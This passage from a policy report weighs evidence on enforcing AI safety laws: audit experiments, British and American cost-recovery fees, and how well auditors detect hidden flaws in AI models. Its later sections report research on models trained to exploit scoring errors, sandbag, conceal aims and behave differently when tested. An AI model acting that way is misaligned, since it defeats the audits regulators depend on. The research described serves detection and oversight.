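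The NBER paper *Evidence from a Tax Audit Experiment in Denmark* concludes that Danes pay their taxes mostly because cheating is difficult, and less because they are reluctant to cheat. The experiment doesn't quite prove this, because the researchers randomised the audits and letters but could not randomise which income an employer or bank reported. Self-employed people may also differ from employees in other ways. The 37 per cent evasion figure could also be too low, because auditors can count only the evasion they find.

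Even so, a gap this large suggests where an AI regulator should look for information. A cloud company's records could confirm how much computing power a developer used to train a model. An outside evaluator could send its test results to the regulator and the developer at the same time, and business customers could report incidents themselves. A developer would then run a much bigger risk by misreporting any of these. Conduct inside the company, such as skipping a promised test or using an unreleased model carelessly, resembles self-reported income. Unless employees speak up, only an audit is likely to reveal it, so expensive audits should concentrate there.

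The effect of the letters is less useful to a state such as Illinois, where every large developer already knows that it will have an audit each year, but not whether the auditor will find anything.

### When a charge becomes a price

The studies so far suggest that a higher chance of being caught improves behaviour, or at least does no harm. But *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), a study of Israeli day-care centres by the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini, found that a small penalty can make behaviour worse.

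"A Fine Is a Price" (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) reports an experiment at ten day-care centres in Haifa where some parents regularly arrived late. After four weeks, six of the centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels, then less than $3, for parents who came more than ten minutes late. Late pickups at those centres roughly doubled, and they did not fall back to their earlier level when the fine was dropped about three months later.

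One explanation is that parents had felt guilty about making a teacher wait, and the fine turned the teacher's time into something they could buy. Gneezy and Rustichini also offer a less psychological explanation. Before the fine, parents did not know what the centre might do to frequent latecomers, and perhaps feared that it would refuse to keep their child. They learned from the 10-shekel fine that the consequences were mild. Under either explanation, removing the fine would not undo what parents had learned.

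The study covered only ten centres in one city, and it doesn't show that fines in general backfire. The fine was tiny, and a fine of 500 shekels would very likely have made most parents arrive on time. The parents were also in a very different position from a company with a legal department.

But a cost charge could be unusually easy to mistake for a price. It arrives as an invoice listing hours and rates, and its official purpose is to repay the regulator, not to condemn what the company did. If a developer pays the bill and hears nothing more, its managers could reasonably conclude that the matter is settled.

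Charging violators is riskiest when the expected payment is small compared with what the developer gains by violating. A developer that regards the charge purely as a price will still run a safety test if it expects to pay more for skipping the test than it would gain. But if the gain is much larger than the expected payment, a developer that used to run the test out of duty may start weighing the two and stop running it.

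A regulator can make the charge seem less like the price of a violation by publishing the finding, adding a fine, and ordering the developer to run the missing test before it releases the model. Parents who paid 10 shekels got an extra half hour of childcare, but a developer that has to fix the violation as well as pay for the investigation gets nothing for its money.

### Frequent small fines or rare large ones

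Becker's argument for rare, heavy fines assumes that offenders respond only to the average penalty. Laboratory experiments can test this assumption cleanly, because the experimenter sets the chance of punishment and the size of the fine, and tells participants both.

The results are mixed on whether larger or more likely penalties deter more. In experiments published in 2012, the economist Lana Friesen found that raising the penalty reduced violations more than an equivalent increase in the chance of punishment. The studies of real crime that Becker cited had usually found the opposite. One possible reason is that criminals have only a vague idea of their chances of being punished, whereas laboratory participants know theirs exactly. AI developers are probably in between, because they know how often the law requires an audit but have to guess how good the auditor is. Laboratory participants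 also risk only small sums, so the experiments cannot show how a company would respond to a fine that might bankrupt it.

In October 2026 the computer scientists Wang, Du and colleagues tested the same question on language models in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*. They used a common training method in which a small model writes answers, a second model scores them, and the training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more frequent. The scoring model makes mistakes, and the model in training learns to exploit them. One scoring model, for example, rewarded confident detail without checking facts. A model trained with it invented details about 97 per cent of the non-existent studies, laws and towns the researchers asked about, up from 83 per cent before training.

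The researchers then added random audits. In an audit, two more capable scoring models replaced the flawed one, and the answer lost extra points if the flawed model had overrated it by more than a set amount. The researchers audited 2, 5 or 20 per cent of answers, and lowered the penalty at higher audit rates so that the rate multiplied by the penalty stayed the same. They trained three models at each rate. Separate AI judges then compared each model's answers with those it had given before the training.

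| Share of answers audited | Relative size of fine | How often judges preferred the new answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 66.6% |
| 2% | 50 | 67.2% |
| 20% | 5 | 71.4% |

The judges' preference rose by about 4 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the audit rate, with a margin of error from 1.6 to 6.5 points. Rare, heavy fines reduced the share of the rise in the model's score that came from exploiting the flawed scoring model, from 41 per cent without audits to 20 per cent at a 2 per cent audit rate. But the judges barely noticed an improvement in the answers.

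These subjects were AI models in training, and the likely mechanism does not apply well to companies. Training adjusts a model a little after each batch of answers, and Wang and colleagues found that a rare, enormous fine let a few answers dominate an adjustment. A model in training has no expectations about fines, whereas a company's lawyers can consider a $50 million fine before the company has ever paid one. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about how to regulate AI companies, though it offers some evidence about how to train models.

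It also held the expected fine constant but not the cost of the audits. Checking 20 per cent of answers takes ten times as many audits as checking 2 per cent. At $5 million per audit, a regulator overseeing eight developers would spend an average of $8 million a year at the higher rate and $800,000 at the lower one. Frequent audits may not be worth the extra money, even though they may deter better for the same expected fine.

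Wang and colleagues also tried targeted audits, which checked an answer whenever two flawed scoring models disagreed about it by more than a fixed amount. Per audit, these improved the answers about as much as random ones did. The model showed slight signs of having learned to keep its answers just below the audit threshold, though this could be chance. A developer's staff could do the same deliberately if a regulator announced exactly what would trigger an investigation. A regulator would be sensible to choose most of its targets on suspicion, as in Gujarat, and keep some audits random.

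### Which design features have causal support

Of the ways to make AI audits honest, the Gujarat package has the best evidence behind it. Under that package, an outsider assigns the auditor, a central pool pays a fixed fee, and somebody re-checks a random share of the work. The evidence supports the package as a whole, so a state that adopts only one part shouldn't expect the same result. Illinois has gone only a small part of the way. Its act bans payment by results but does not provide for random re-checks.

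The evidence for frequent audits is more mixed. The Danish letters and the American safety inspections suggest that companies with little reason to expect an inspection would behave better if they expected one. The second Gujarat experiment suggests that a regulator gains much less from adding visits without raising the penalty for ordinary violations.

There is no direct experimental evidence for a cost charge, and AI regulators are unlikely to produce any soon. If a state charged four of its eight developers and exempted the rest, one unusual company could determine the result. A state could, however, run a useful experiment on the audits themselves. If auditors verified 50 promises in each developer's framework, 400 in all, the state could pick 80 at random and have a different auditor recheck them. Within a year it would have a rough idea of how often auditors miss a violation that another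 auditor can find, and therefore how often a violator would escape the charge.

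## What happens where violators are already charged

Nobody has run an experiment on a cost charge, but since October 2012 Britain has billed businesses for the work of discovering their safety breaches, through the Health and Safety Executive's Fee for Intervention. The scheme shows that a regulator can charge this way on a large scale for years. Its record contains much less evidence that the bills make workplaces safer.

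### How HSE charges for a breach

An HSE inspector's advice is free, whether spoken or written. But if the inspector finds a fault and thinks it is serious enough to write formally to the business and require action, it counts as a "material breach" and the business has to pay. HSE's *What is FFI?* explains that the inspector must name the law in the letter, give reasons and warn that a fee is due. The fee covers the whole original visit, plus time spent on reports, specialist advice and helping the business put things right.

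Suppose an inspector spends three hours on a routine visit to a factory, finds one unguarded machine, and spends two more hours writing the letter and checking the repair. At the current rate of £188 an hour, the factory owes £940. If the guard had been in place, the visit would have cost it nothing.

The inspector's opinion is enough to create the debt, and HSE has little room to waive it. HSE says the regulations require it to recover its costs from businesses in material breach, although it offers some flexibility to those in financial hardship. California's chiropractic board, by contrast, can reduce or cancel its charge. An HSE inspector who thinks a bill would be too harsh has to be lenient earlier, by giving advice instead of writing the letter. The same habit would do more damage in AI regulation, where an inspector who did not want to trigger a $5 million bill over a small breach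 might record it as advice. The regulator would then have no formal finding to rely on if the developer repeated the breach.

### What the fee brings in

HSE charged £124 an hour in the scheme's early years, according to Doyle Clayton's *Fee for Intervention Effective and Should Stay* (2014). The rate rose from £129 to £154 in April 2019, as Out-Law's *HSE increases fee for intervention charge for firms* reports, and has been £188 since April 2026. HSE sets the rate to recover the full cost of the work, and a minister approves it.

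The table's amounts for the first 16 months come from Construction Management's *Fees intervention working says HSE internal report*, and the later ones come from HSE's *Annual Report and Accounts 2024/25* (2025). Dividing each amount by the hourly rate gives a rough estimate of the hours HSE billed.

| Period | Hourly rate | Amount | Approximate hours billed per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2012 to January 2014 | £124 | £10.7m (£8.0m a year) | 65,000 |
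| 2023/24 | £166 | £15.4m | 93,000 |
| 2024/25 | £174 | £17.2m | 99,000 |

The hours are slightly too high, because the bills include some other costs, and the first period includes the months when HSE was still starting up. Even so, HSE now seems to bill for about 50% more time than it did at the beginning.

Most early bills were small. The average invoice up to July 2013 was £484, according to HSM's *FFI*, or just under four hours' work, which would now cost about £730. Cedrec's *Format for Fee for Intervention figures revealed* (2013) reports that 70 per cent of the 1,148 invoices from the first two months were for less than £500 and only 10 per cent were for more than £1,000. Only 11.6 per cent of the bills came from complaints or reported accidents, according to HSM, so HSE found most of the breaches on visits it had planned itself.

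In 2024/25 the fee covered 99 per cent of the costs that HSE attributed to it. Those costs presumably exclude visits that found nothing, since nobody can be charged for them. That would help explain why the figure is so much higher than in the earlier calculation, where violators repaid only a few per cent of what a regulator spent on audits. The fee brought in about 5.5 per cent of the £310 million that HSE spent on all its work that year, and the government provided £206 million.

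HSE can also ask a court for its costs when it prosecutes, which is closer to what an American state would do after suing an AI developer. In 2024/25 it recorded £1.96 million from court awards, down from £4.53 million the year before. It completed 246 prosecutions, an average of roughly £8,000 per prosecution, and HSE notes that an award can be less than what it spent on the work. The Fee for Intervention brought in almost nine times as much, mainly because it applies to thousands of ordinary breaches that never reach a court. An AI regulator could not plan a budget around court awards from a handful of cases.

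HSE also charges sites that store large amounts of dangerous chemicals by the hour, whether or not they have broken the law. The same accounts show that it lost £1.2 million on this work in 2024/25, mostly because trainees, who draw salaries but do less chargeable work, had replaced experienced staff who left. An AI regulator could easily have the same problem, because developers can hire away the few people who know how to audit them.

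### Whether businesses behaved better

Martin Temple reviewed HSE for the government in 2013 and 2014. His brief did not cover the Fee for Intervention, but so many people complained about it that he felt he had to address it, according to Logistics Matters. He accepted the principle of charging businesses in breach, but worried that inspectors' decisions would be, or would seem to be, "skewed by the need to raise income". He recommended phasing the fee out unless the government could break the link between the charges and HSE's funding, or could show that the benefits outweighed the harm.

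Temple had an interest in the matter because he chaired EEF, the trade body for British manufacturers, and HSE had billed manufacturers for 39 per cent of the amount it invoiced by January 2014. But some inspectors disliked the fee too. Construction Management's *HSE triennial review and fees intervention* reports that Prospect, the inspectors' union, said HSE had lost experienced staff because of budget cuts and the difficulties the fee caused.

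The government responded by having a panel review the scheme, and the panel reported in June 2014. Its members included representatives of a trade union, small businesses and the government department responsible for HSE. The panel recommended keeping the fee. It concluded that inspectors and businesses generally still worked together, and it "could find no compelling evidence" that HSE was using the fee as a "cash cow", according to The Construction Index's *HSE recommended to keep FFI*. The panel saw no other way to achieve the same aims.

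News reports said the panel had found the scheme effective, but the panel meant effective at moving the cost of enforcement from taxpayers to businesses that broke the law. A scheme can fully achieve that without preventing any injuries. LRB Consulting's *Fee for Intervention* notes that the panel also admitted it was difficult to make definitive judgements after such a short time.

HSE's more recent surveys of businesses it has visited are encouraging. In 2024/25, 77 per cent said they had taken action because of the visit, and 91 per cent said the outcome was proportionate to the risks. But the businesses might have acted because of the inspector's advice, a formal order to fix the fault, or fear of prosecution, rather than fear of a bill. Fear of prosecution is probably much stronger than fear of a bill, as courts imposed more than £33 million in fines that year, or about £140,000 per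 conviction.

The effect of the fee is hard to isolate because HSE introduced it everywhere at once, which leaves no obvious comparison group. Local councils inspect most shops and offices and do not charge the fee. Comparing injuries there with injuries at the workplaces HSE inspects would not be very convincing, because offices differ from building sites in so many ways.

AI regulators can learn more about administration than about deterrence from the British experience. It shows that inspectors can record their hours, send thousands of bills and still get along with most of the businesses they inspect. It is harder to know whether relations would stay good if a bill came to several million dollars.

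### The OCS case

Until 2017, a business that disputed a bill took its case to a panel of two HSE representatives and one independent person. If it lost, it also paid £129 an hour for the panel's time, according to the National Law Review. OCS, a facilities management company, challenged this arrangement in the High Court after HSE rejected its appeals against several findings.

Mr Justice Kerr allowed the case to proceed. Temple Garden Chambers' *HSE's Fee for Intervention Appeals process to be judicially reviewed* (2016) reports that he thought it arguable that HSE was unlawfully acting as "judge in its own cause". Temple Garden Chambers' *Keith Morton KC succeeds in challenge* (2017) reports that HSE settled shortly before the hearing in March 2017 and agreed to set aside two of its findings against OCS, so the court never ruled on whether the old process was lawful. OCS told the trade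 magazine SHP that it objected to the process's lack of independence, fairness and transparency, not to the fee itself.

Under the settlement, HSE had to let businesses see its evidence and make submissions to an independent panel (*Fee for intervention FFI*, from Designing Buildings, lists the changes). A lawyer chairs the present panel, and its two other members have practical experience of managing health and safety. According to HSE's *What if I don't agree with my invoice?*, the panel considers whether the law allows HSE to recover the costs, whether the time was reasonable, and whether HSE recorded it correctly. A business gets its money back if it wins but has to pay for the panel if it loses.

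California's Supreme Court would probably object to that last rule, as it objected to making teachers pay for the adjudicator. The British rule also makes small bills hardly worth disputing. If three panel members spend even two hours each on a £730 invoice, their time could easily cost more than the invoice. A low number of disputes would therefore be weak evidence that inspectors were usually right.

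Figures on disputes are hard to find. The table of charges in HSE's accounts gives the scheme's income and costs, but not how many businesses disputed a bill or how many of them won. In May 2023 someone asked HSE for the number of invoices connected with employment tribunal appeals that businesses had queried, and the number of those queries that had succeeded. HSE refused to answer. The ICO, Britain's freedom of information regulator, agreed that the request was vexatious, though it criticised HSE for replying late. Without these counts, outsiders cannot estimate how likely an HSE finding is to survive a dispute, or tell whether the independent panel changed that likelihood.

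An AI regulator that decided disputes over its own bills could expect a lawsuit over the first one. A developer facing a $5 million bill would be much more willing to fight than a builder who owes £730, and it would first attack any weakness in the procedure. HSE kept its old disputes panel for more than four years, probably because so few of the businesses it billed had enough at stake to go to court.

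### A fee that America does not collect

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has been able to charge for some inspections since the Food Safety Modernization Act of 2011. If an inspection finds a serious breach related to food safety, the FDA returns to check that the company has fixed it, and the company is supposed to pay for the return visit. A technical fault such as the wrong font size on a label does not trigger the fee.

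FDA's *Food Safety Modernization Act Domestic and Foreign Facility Reinspection* (2025) set the hourly rate for reinspections at $339 in the United States and $376 abroad for the year to September 2026. The agency calculated that an employee costs it $367,125 a year, including rent and equipment, and has 1,160 hours for assignments after holidays, training, travel and meetings. That comes to $316 an hour, and travel costs make up the rest. The average domestic food inspection takes about 45 hours, so a reinspection of the same length would cost a company around $15,300.

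But the FDA does not send the bills. Daily Intake's *FDA Releases Fiscal Year 2020 Fee Rates* (2019) found that the agency had published rates every year since fiscal 2012 without collecting anything. The agency's later reports to Congress show that it also collected nothing in fiscal 2021, 2022 and 2024. It carried out reinspections in 2024, according to FDA's *Fees Assessed and Collected FY 2024*, but charged nobody for them. In its July 2025 notice, the agency repeated that it did not intend to send invoices yet.

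Congress told the FDA to consider how the fees would burden small businesses, and in 2011 the agency acknowledged that paying the full cost could cause some of them severe hardship. It promised not to bill anyone until it had published guidance on how companies could apply for a reduction. Fourteen years later, it still had not published the guidance, so the fees remained on hold. The delay has also benefited large food companies that could easily afford $15,300.

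In 2024 the FDA did collect $104,825 under the same part of the act, but the money came from seven importers who had volunteered to pay for faster entry of their goods. An outside foundation has urged the agency to make more use of its power to charge. The FDA has asked Congress to let it charge a fixed fee for each reinspection, which would be simpler to administer. Its fee announcement for fiscal 2027, FDA (2026), covers only two voluntary programmes. The agency's online list, *Fees under the FSMA*, shows no reinspection rate for 2027 either, but it also omits the 2026 rate, so it may be out of date.

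A fee cannot deter companies that know they will not have to pay it. The FDA's problem would matter less for large frontier developers, because a company with revenues above $500 million is not a small business. It could matter under California's proposed ASSURE Act, which would also cover well-funded start-ups without revenue. Legislators could avoid the problem by writing any hardship exemption into the statute, or by requiring the regulator to bill large developers while it works out the rules for small ones.

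### When the regulator needs the money

Evidence from American traffic policing gives some support to Temple's worry about inspectors who look for chargeable faults. *Red Ink in the Rearview Mirror* (Thomas Garrett and Gary Wagner, 2009) compared traffic tickets with local government revenue in North Carolina counties. Police wrote significantly more tickets in the year after revenue fell, but no fewer after it rose. When revenue fell 10 per cent faster, the growth rate of tickets was 6.4 per cent higher. This is a modest effect, since a ticket count that would have grown by 5 per cent in a year would instead grow by about 5.3 per cent.

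The study's main weakness is that revenue does not fall at random. A local recession that cuts revenue might also change how people drive or how counties use their police. But it is hard to see why those changes would increase tickets after bad years without reducing them after good ones.

North Carolina's constitution gives the proceeds of fines to public schools in the county, so police departments did not keep the money. This makes the result more troubling for people who design cost charges, because paying the charges into another public fund may not be enough if the officials who oversee the inspectors still benefit from the money.

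HSE says it aims to recover its costs without making a significant surplus, and the fee ran small deficits in both 2023/24 and 2024/25. But HSE pays inspectors' salaries whether or not they find a breach, so an extra chargeable hour in 2024/25 brought in £174 at almost no extra cost. That would give an agency short of money a reason to charge for more hours, even if the fee made no profit overall.

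HSE is probably better protected by sending thousands of small bills and depending on them for only a twentieth of its spending, so no single finding affects its budget. A state with eight large frontier developers would be in the opposite position. In the earlier Illinois example, one $5 million charge would exceed the agency's entire yearly budget of $4 million, and every official working on the case would know that.

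The American food law has two useful protections, though the FDA has not yet needed them for reinspections. The agency may spend each fee only on the activity it was charged for, and it must refund the fees if Congress cuts its ordinary food-safety budget below the 2009 level, adjusted over time. Congress therefore cannot replace that budget with fees from violators.

Some enforcement driven by revenue may also be good for the public, because a financial reason to do more can help when a regulator is doing too little. In *More Tickets, Fewer Accidents*, Michael Makowsky and Thomas Stratmann (2011) used budget shortfalls in Massachusetts towns to separate the effect of tickets on safety from the tendency of police to write more tickets on dangerous roads. They found that the extra tickets reduced accidents and injuries.

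This defence works better for speeding than for AI safety. A driver caught by radar at 90 miles an hour was speeding, whatever the officer's motive. But a finding that a developer's tests were not "appropriate" depends on judgement, and a regulator that needs the money may judge more harshly without being consciously dishonest. Independent review of both the finding and the bill is therefore more important for AI than for traffic.

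Not every agency will use a charge aggressively. For more than a decade, the FDA could have collected money from companies with serious food-safety breaches, but it chose not to.

### How sanctions affect other companies

A cost charge would be most valuable if billing one developer made the others more careful. Nobody can tell from HSE's records whether this happens. Economists have looked for such effects in American pollution and workplace-safety data, but they studied fines, publicity and closer scrutiny rather than cost charges.

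Jay Shimshack and Michael Ward (2005), in *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance*, studied water pollution from pulp and paper mills. One additional fine reduced the statewide violation rate by about two-thirds in the following year. For example, if 6 per cent of the mills' reports would otherwise have shown a violation, about 2 per cent would do so after the fine. Other mills improved almost as much as the fined mill, apparently because they concluded that the regulator had become serious about enforcement. Non-monetary sanctions had no detectable effect.

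This is the most encouraging evidence for a charge on violators, since it suggests that a single fine can influence a whole industry. The biggest doubt is whether the fine caused the improvement. A state that starts fining polluters may also be getting tougher in other ways, for instance by warning mills privately. The mills also measured and reported their own pollution, so they may have reported a larger improvement than they made.

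With only eight large developers, all of them would hear about a fine immediately. But a mill manager learned from a neighbour's fine that a known type of violation, easily visible in monthly figures, would now be fined. If a developer is fined for an obvious violation such as a missing filing, the others will check their own filings, but they may learn nothing about their chance of being caught with a hidden capability.

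Publicity can have a similar effect. In 2009 OSHA, the federal workplace-safety regulator, began issuing press releases about employers whose penalties exceeded a cut-off, generally around $40,000. In *Regulation by Shaming* (2020), Matthew Johnson compared workplaces near those with penalties just above and just below the cut-off. After a press release, inspectors found 73 per cent fewer violations at other workplaces in the same industry within five kilometres. Johnson estimates that OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections to achieve the same reduction.

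Workplaces just above and just below the cut-off should be very similar, which makes this study more convincing than a simple comparison of publicised and unpublicised cases. The result would be misleading if officials had raised certain penalties above the cut-off to get a press release. The estimate also applies only to penalties near the cut-off, and much larger or smaller cases might have a different effect.

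Johnson's evidence suggests that employers feared their workers' reaction. AI developers compete fiercely for a small number of researchers, some of whom care a great deal about safety, so a published finding might hurt developers more than the charge. However, journalists already write about the leading developers every day, so one more press release would probably affect them less than it would a small-town employer that might never otherwise appear in the news. Even so, a regulator that bills violators privately gives up a cheap deterrent.

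Regulators can also treat repeat offenders more severely. The US Environmental Protection Agency designates some plants with serious or unresolved air pollution violations as high-priority violators, which brings more scrutiny and larger fines. In *Escalation of Scrutiny*, Wesley Blundell, Gautam Gowrisankaran and Ashley Langer (2020) modelled how plants decide when to invest in cleaner equipment and fitted the model to enforcement records. They estimate that ending this escalation while keeping overall fines constant would raise pollution damage by 164 per cent.

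The threat of harsher treatment later gives a plant a reason to fix its problems now, so the regulator does not have to impose many heavy fines. Nobody has observed what happens when the agency stops escalating, so the 164 per cent figure comes from a simulation. It could be badly wrong if plants do not look ahead in the way the model assumes.

New York and Illinois triple the maximum fine after the first violation, while California does not raise its maximum for repeat violations. HSE charges a business the same £188 an hour for its tenth breach as for its first. A pure cost charge has to work this way because the regulator's costs do not depend on the violator's history, though the bill might shrink with repetition as inspectors learn where to look. Escalation therefore has to come from the fine or from more frequent audits.

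### Violations that nobody found

Enforcement records contain only the violations that somebody discovered, so recorded violations can fall even when the true number rises. Suppose a state introduces a cost charge for AI developers and finds 10 violations the next year, down from 20. If its audits catch half of all violations in both years, the true number has fallen from 40 to 20 and the policy is a success. But if developers have responded by hiding violations better and audits now catch only one in five, the true number has risen from 40 to 50.

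HSE's income grew from £15.4 million in 2023/24 to £17.2 million in 2024/25. About two-fifths of the increase came from a higher hourly rate. The rest may have come from businesses breaking the law more often, inspectors getting better at finding breaches, or cases taking longer.

Researchers can sometimes get around the problem with a measurement that the regulated parties do not control. Many American air pollution monitors take a reading only once every six days, on a public schedule. In *Unwatched Pollution* (2021), Eric Zou used satellite images to compare air quality on monitored and unmonitored days. Fine-particle pollution was about 1.6 per cent lower on monitored days. The gap was larger when a city was at risk of breaking the legal limit, and cities issued more air quality warnings on monitored days. Official readings could not have revealed the gap because there were none for the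 other five days.

The six-day cycle falls on a different day of the week each time, so weekly patterns of traffic and industry cannot explain the gap. The satellite data are the weaker part of the study because they only approximate what people breathe. The satellite estimates particles in the whole column of air above a place and cannot measure through clouds. The average difference is also small, at 1.6 per cent. Even so, it is good evidence that people who know when a regulator is looking will adjust their behaviour.

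A yearly AI audit is also predictable. A developer could follow its framework carefully in the months the auditor will examine most closely and less carefully afterwards. Unlike a monitor that is switched off, an auditor with access to the whole year's records can check the other months, but only if the developer kept those records and did not alter them. No satellite can show whether a developer skipped a safety test or concealed what a model could do, so to estimate how many violations an AI audit misses, researchers have to plant some and see whether the auditors find them.

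## What AI audits can and cannot detect

Since 2025, several groups of researchers have planted flaws in AI models and asked auditors to find them. In the easiest of these tests, an AI auditor found almost every flaw in about 15 minutes. In the hardest, a team of specialists spent 160 hours and did worse than random guessing would be expected to do. An audit of a real developer also involves checking its documents and internal controls, and there is less evidence on how well auditors find problems in those.

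### Searching for planted flaws

In 2025 researchers at Anthropic trained a language model to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers, and then to conceal this aim. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams that investigated the model discovered what it was doing. Goyal and colleagues add that a team with the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and training data succeeded, while the team that could only send it questions failed. A regulator should not treat this as a detection probability of 75 per cent, because the four teams all examined the same flaw in the same model. They also had no harmless model to examine, so the test could not measure how often they would have wrongly accused a developer.

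*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a later test, by the UK's AI Security Institute and its partners, that did include harmless models. One group prepared five models for another to audit. Two sandbagged, meaning they hid part of their ability on some tests, which makes them a fair stand-in for models with hidden capabilities. The other three were harmless but had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives. The team of three or four auditors had 160 person-hours. They identified one sandbagger, missed the other and wrongly flagged all three harmless models as sandbaggers.

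The team then got another 80 hours and permission to train the models further. Training on a single worked example was enough to bring out a sandbagging model's full ability, and the team identified the one it had missed. But the same training sometimes improved harmless models too, and the team still judged only two of the five models correctly. Results from one team and five models cannot give a reliable detection rate, but they suggest that false findings may be as serious a problem as missed violations.

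Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human auditors with an AI agent so that they could repeat the exercise thousands of times. They built 56 language models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users or inventing citations, and trained the models not to admit to them. The agent, which ran on Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5 model, audited each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. When it could only chat with the model, it identified the planted behaviour in 35.5 per cent of audits. With the best tool, which used a second AI model to write many varied texts for the audited model to continue, it succeeded in 58.0 per cent.

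A stronger agent would probably do better today, but Sheshadri and colleagues counted an attempt as a success if any of the agent's ten guesses was right. A regulator could hardly bill a developer based on ten guesses when nine could be wrong.

The highest success rate comes from *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (Liu and Yang, 2026). Liu and Yang trained eight small statistical models to predict how stroke patients would fare, then made 24 copies and planted one flaw in each, such as underestimating the danger to one group of patients. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra audited the copies by requesting predictions, without being able to look inside the models. It found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 attempts, and a typical audit took 16 minutes.

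These models had only 25 inputs, whereas a chatbot can receive any text. The flaws were large, and the auditor's instructions named the three kinds of problem to look for. A simple program that Liu and Yang wrote for this task found all 24.

The AI auditor also reported far too many problems, listing at least one in 21 of 24 audits of the unaltered models. Many of the problems it reported across all the audits were real but tiny quirks. Of the reported problems that Liu and Yang could check, 15 per cent did not appear in the model.

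| Test | Auditor | Planted flaws found | False findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | Four human teams | Three teams of four found the flaw | Not measured |
| Taylor and colleagues, first phase | One human team, 160 hours | One sandbagger of two | All three harmless models accused |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | AI agent with 13 sets of tools | 35.5% of attempts by chat alone, 58.0% with the best tool | Not measured |
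| Liu and Yang | AI agent that could only request predictions | 96% of attempts | At least one problem reported in 21 of 24 audits of unaltered models |

### Planted flaws and real ones

A planted flaw can be easier to find than a real one. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that they deliberately trained each behaviour into the model in a narrow way, which tends to change a small and recognisable part of it. A flaw that emerged gradually over months of ordinary training might leave no such trace. Models may also tend to mention flaws that were planted in them. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), an AI auditor that could only converse with models did much better on those that tended to mention their own planted bias (a correlation of 0.79). An auditor in an experiment also usually knows that there is probably something to find.

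But a planted flaw may also be better hidden than an accidental one. Taylor and colleagues trained their sandbagging models directly to underperform, as a dishonest developer might. They think an accidental flaw could be easier to spot, for example because the model might reveal it in its written reasoning. Tests with planted flaws may therefore be a fair measure of how well audits detect fraud but underestimate how well they detect flaws caused by carelessness.

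The best evidence on both kinds comes from *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026). Kane and colleagues made five pairs of models in which one of each pair misbehaved only in particular circumstances. They tried ten ways of questioning the models, and none could distinguish the two. They then briefly trained each model on examples of the suspected misbehaviour, changing only a small share of its parameters. The models that already had the hidden behaviour learned it faster than those that did not.

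The technique also worked on flaws that nobody had planted. The open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run computer code when it has not, but ordinary test questions did not reveal this. After training that changed 5 per cent of its adjustable numbers, the model showed this behaviour at 64 per cent of the level that unrestricted training produced. Two other kinds of misbehaviour, which an extensive earlier search had not found in the model, stayed at zero. These results are encouraging, but the auditor has to guess the misbehaviour before testing for it, and Kane and colleagues have not yet tried the technique in a realistic audit.

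Models can also behave differently when they detect that they are being tested, so good behaviour during an audit does not guarantee good behaviour afterwards. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) examines this difference in behaviour.

### What more access reveals

Goyal and colleagues measured how much an auditor gains from seeing inside a model. They scored each method by how often it rated a randomly chosen dishonest answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one, so guessing would score 50 per cent. When a developer passed off the model's answer to one question as its answer to another, an auditor who saw only the final answers scored 50 per cent, however much data or computing power it had. Access to the model's inner layers raised the average score to roughly 69 per cent.

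An auditor trying to catch a language model in a lie could partly make up for missing access with more data. With 3,000 conversations and no view of the model's inner layers, the average score was 90 per cent. With 100 conversations and a view of one inner layer, it was 92 per cent, and with 3,000 conversations and one layer, it was 98 per cent. A regulator denied access to the inner layers on trade secret grounds might therefore do nearly as well by demanding more test data.

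These scores fell sharply when the model told a kind of lie that the method had not been trained on. With the most data and full access, the average dropped from 99 to 67 per cent, and for one kind of lie the scores on two of the models were close to chance. Adding more examples of the familiar kind of lie often made the results slightly worse. This is a serious limitation because an auditor of a real developer will not have labelled examples of the deception it is looking for.

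Access also helps only if the auditor can use it. In Sheshadri and colleagues' tests, tools that read the model's internal activity did worse overall than the best tools that only exchanged text with it. On the models trained more strongly against confessing, the auditing agent did about 4 percentage points worse with the internal tools than with plain chat. The agent sometimes had the right clue but followed a different one.

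Brundage and colleagues base their four levels of assurance on access and time:

| Level | Time and access | What an auditor could find | What it would probably miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A few weeks to a few months; queries to the model and some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in the paperwork | Differences between paperwork and practice; any deliberate concealment |
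| 2 | Months; staff interviews, test logs and records of decisions | Negligence and cherry-picked test results, in the areas examined | Secret training runs; long-running concealment |
| 3 | Several years; full access to models and decisions | Most concealment and corner-cutting | Very sophisticated deception |
| 4 | Continuous; several independent teams and tamper-proof records | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

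These are expert judgements, and nobody has measured how many violations an auditor would find at each level. The yearly Illinois audit covers internal controls, as the second level does, but does not require the model tests included even in the first. An auditor could meet every requirement of the Illinois act and still have little chance of discovering a hidden capability.

### Checking documents and controls

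Most violations of the New York and Illinois acts concern what a developer wrote, filed or did, so much of an auditor's work will not involve testing a model.

Documents are the cheapest thing to check. For *Silent Revision* (2026), Zhu collected every public version he could retrieve of twelve developers' safety frameworks and traced 710 commitments from one version to the next. The developers' own accounts of the revisions did not clearly identify 64 per cent of the important changes, or 30 per cent if vague mentions count. Three-quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment, and developers were less likely to announce these than changes that strengthened one. An AI model did the first round of classification and only Zhu reviewed it, so the exact percentages deserve some caution.

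Leaving a change out of the announcement is not necessarily illegal. California requires a developer to justify a material change to its framework, but not to list every altered promise. The study shows that an auditor who reads only the latest version and its announcement can be misled. Anyone can find the changes by comparing the old and new texts, provided somebody has kept the old one. On nine occasions developers replaced a file with a different text without changing the version number. A regulator should therefore keep its own copy of every version, which would cost almost nothing.

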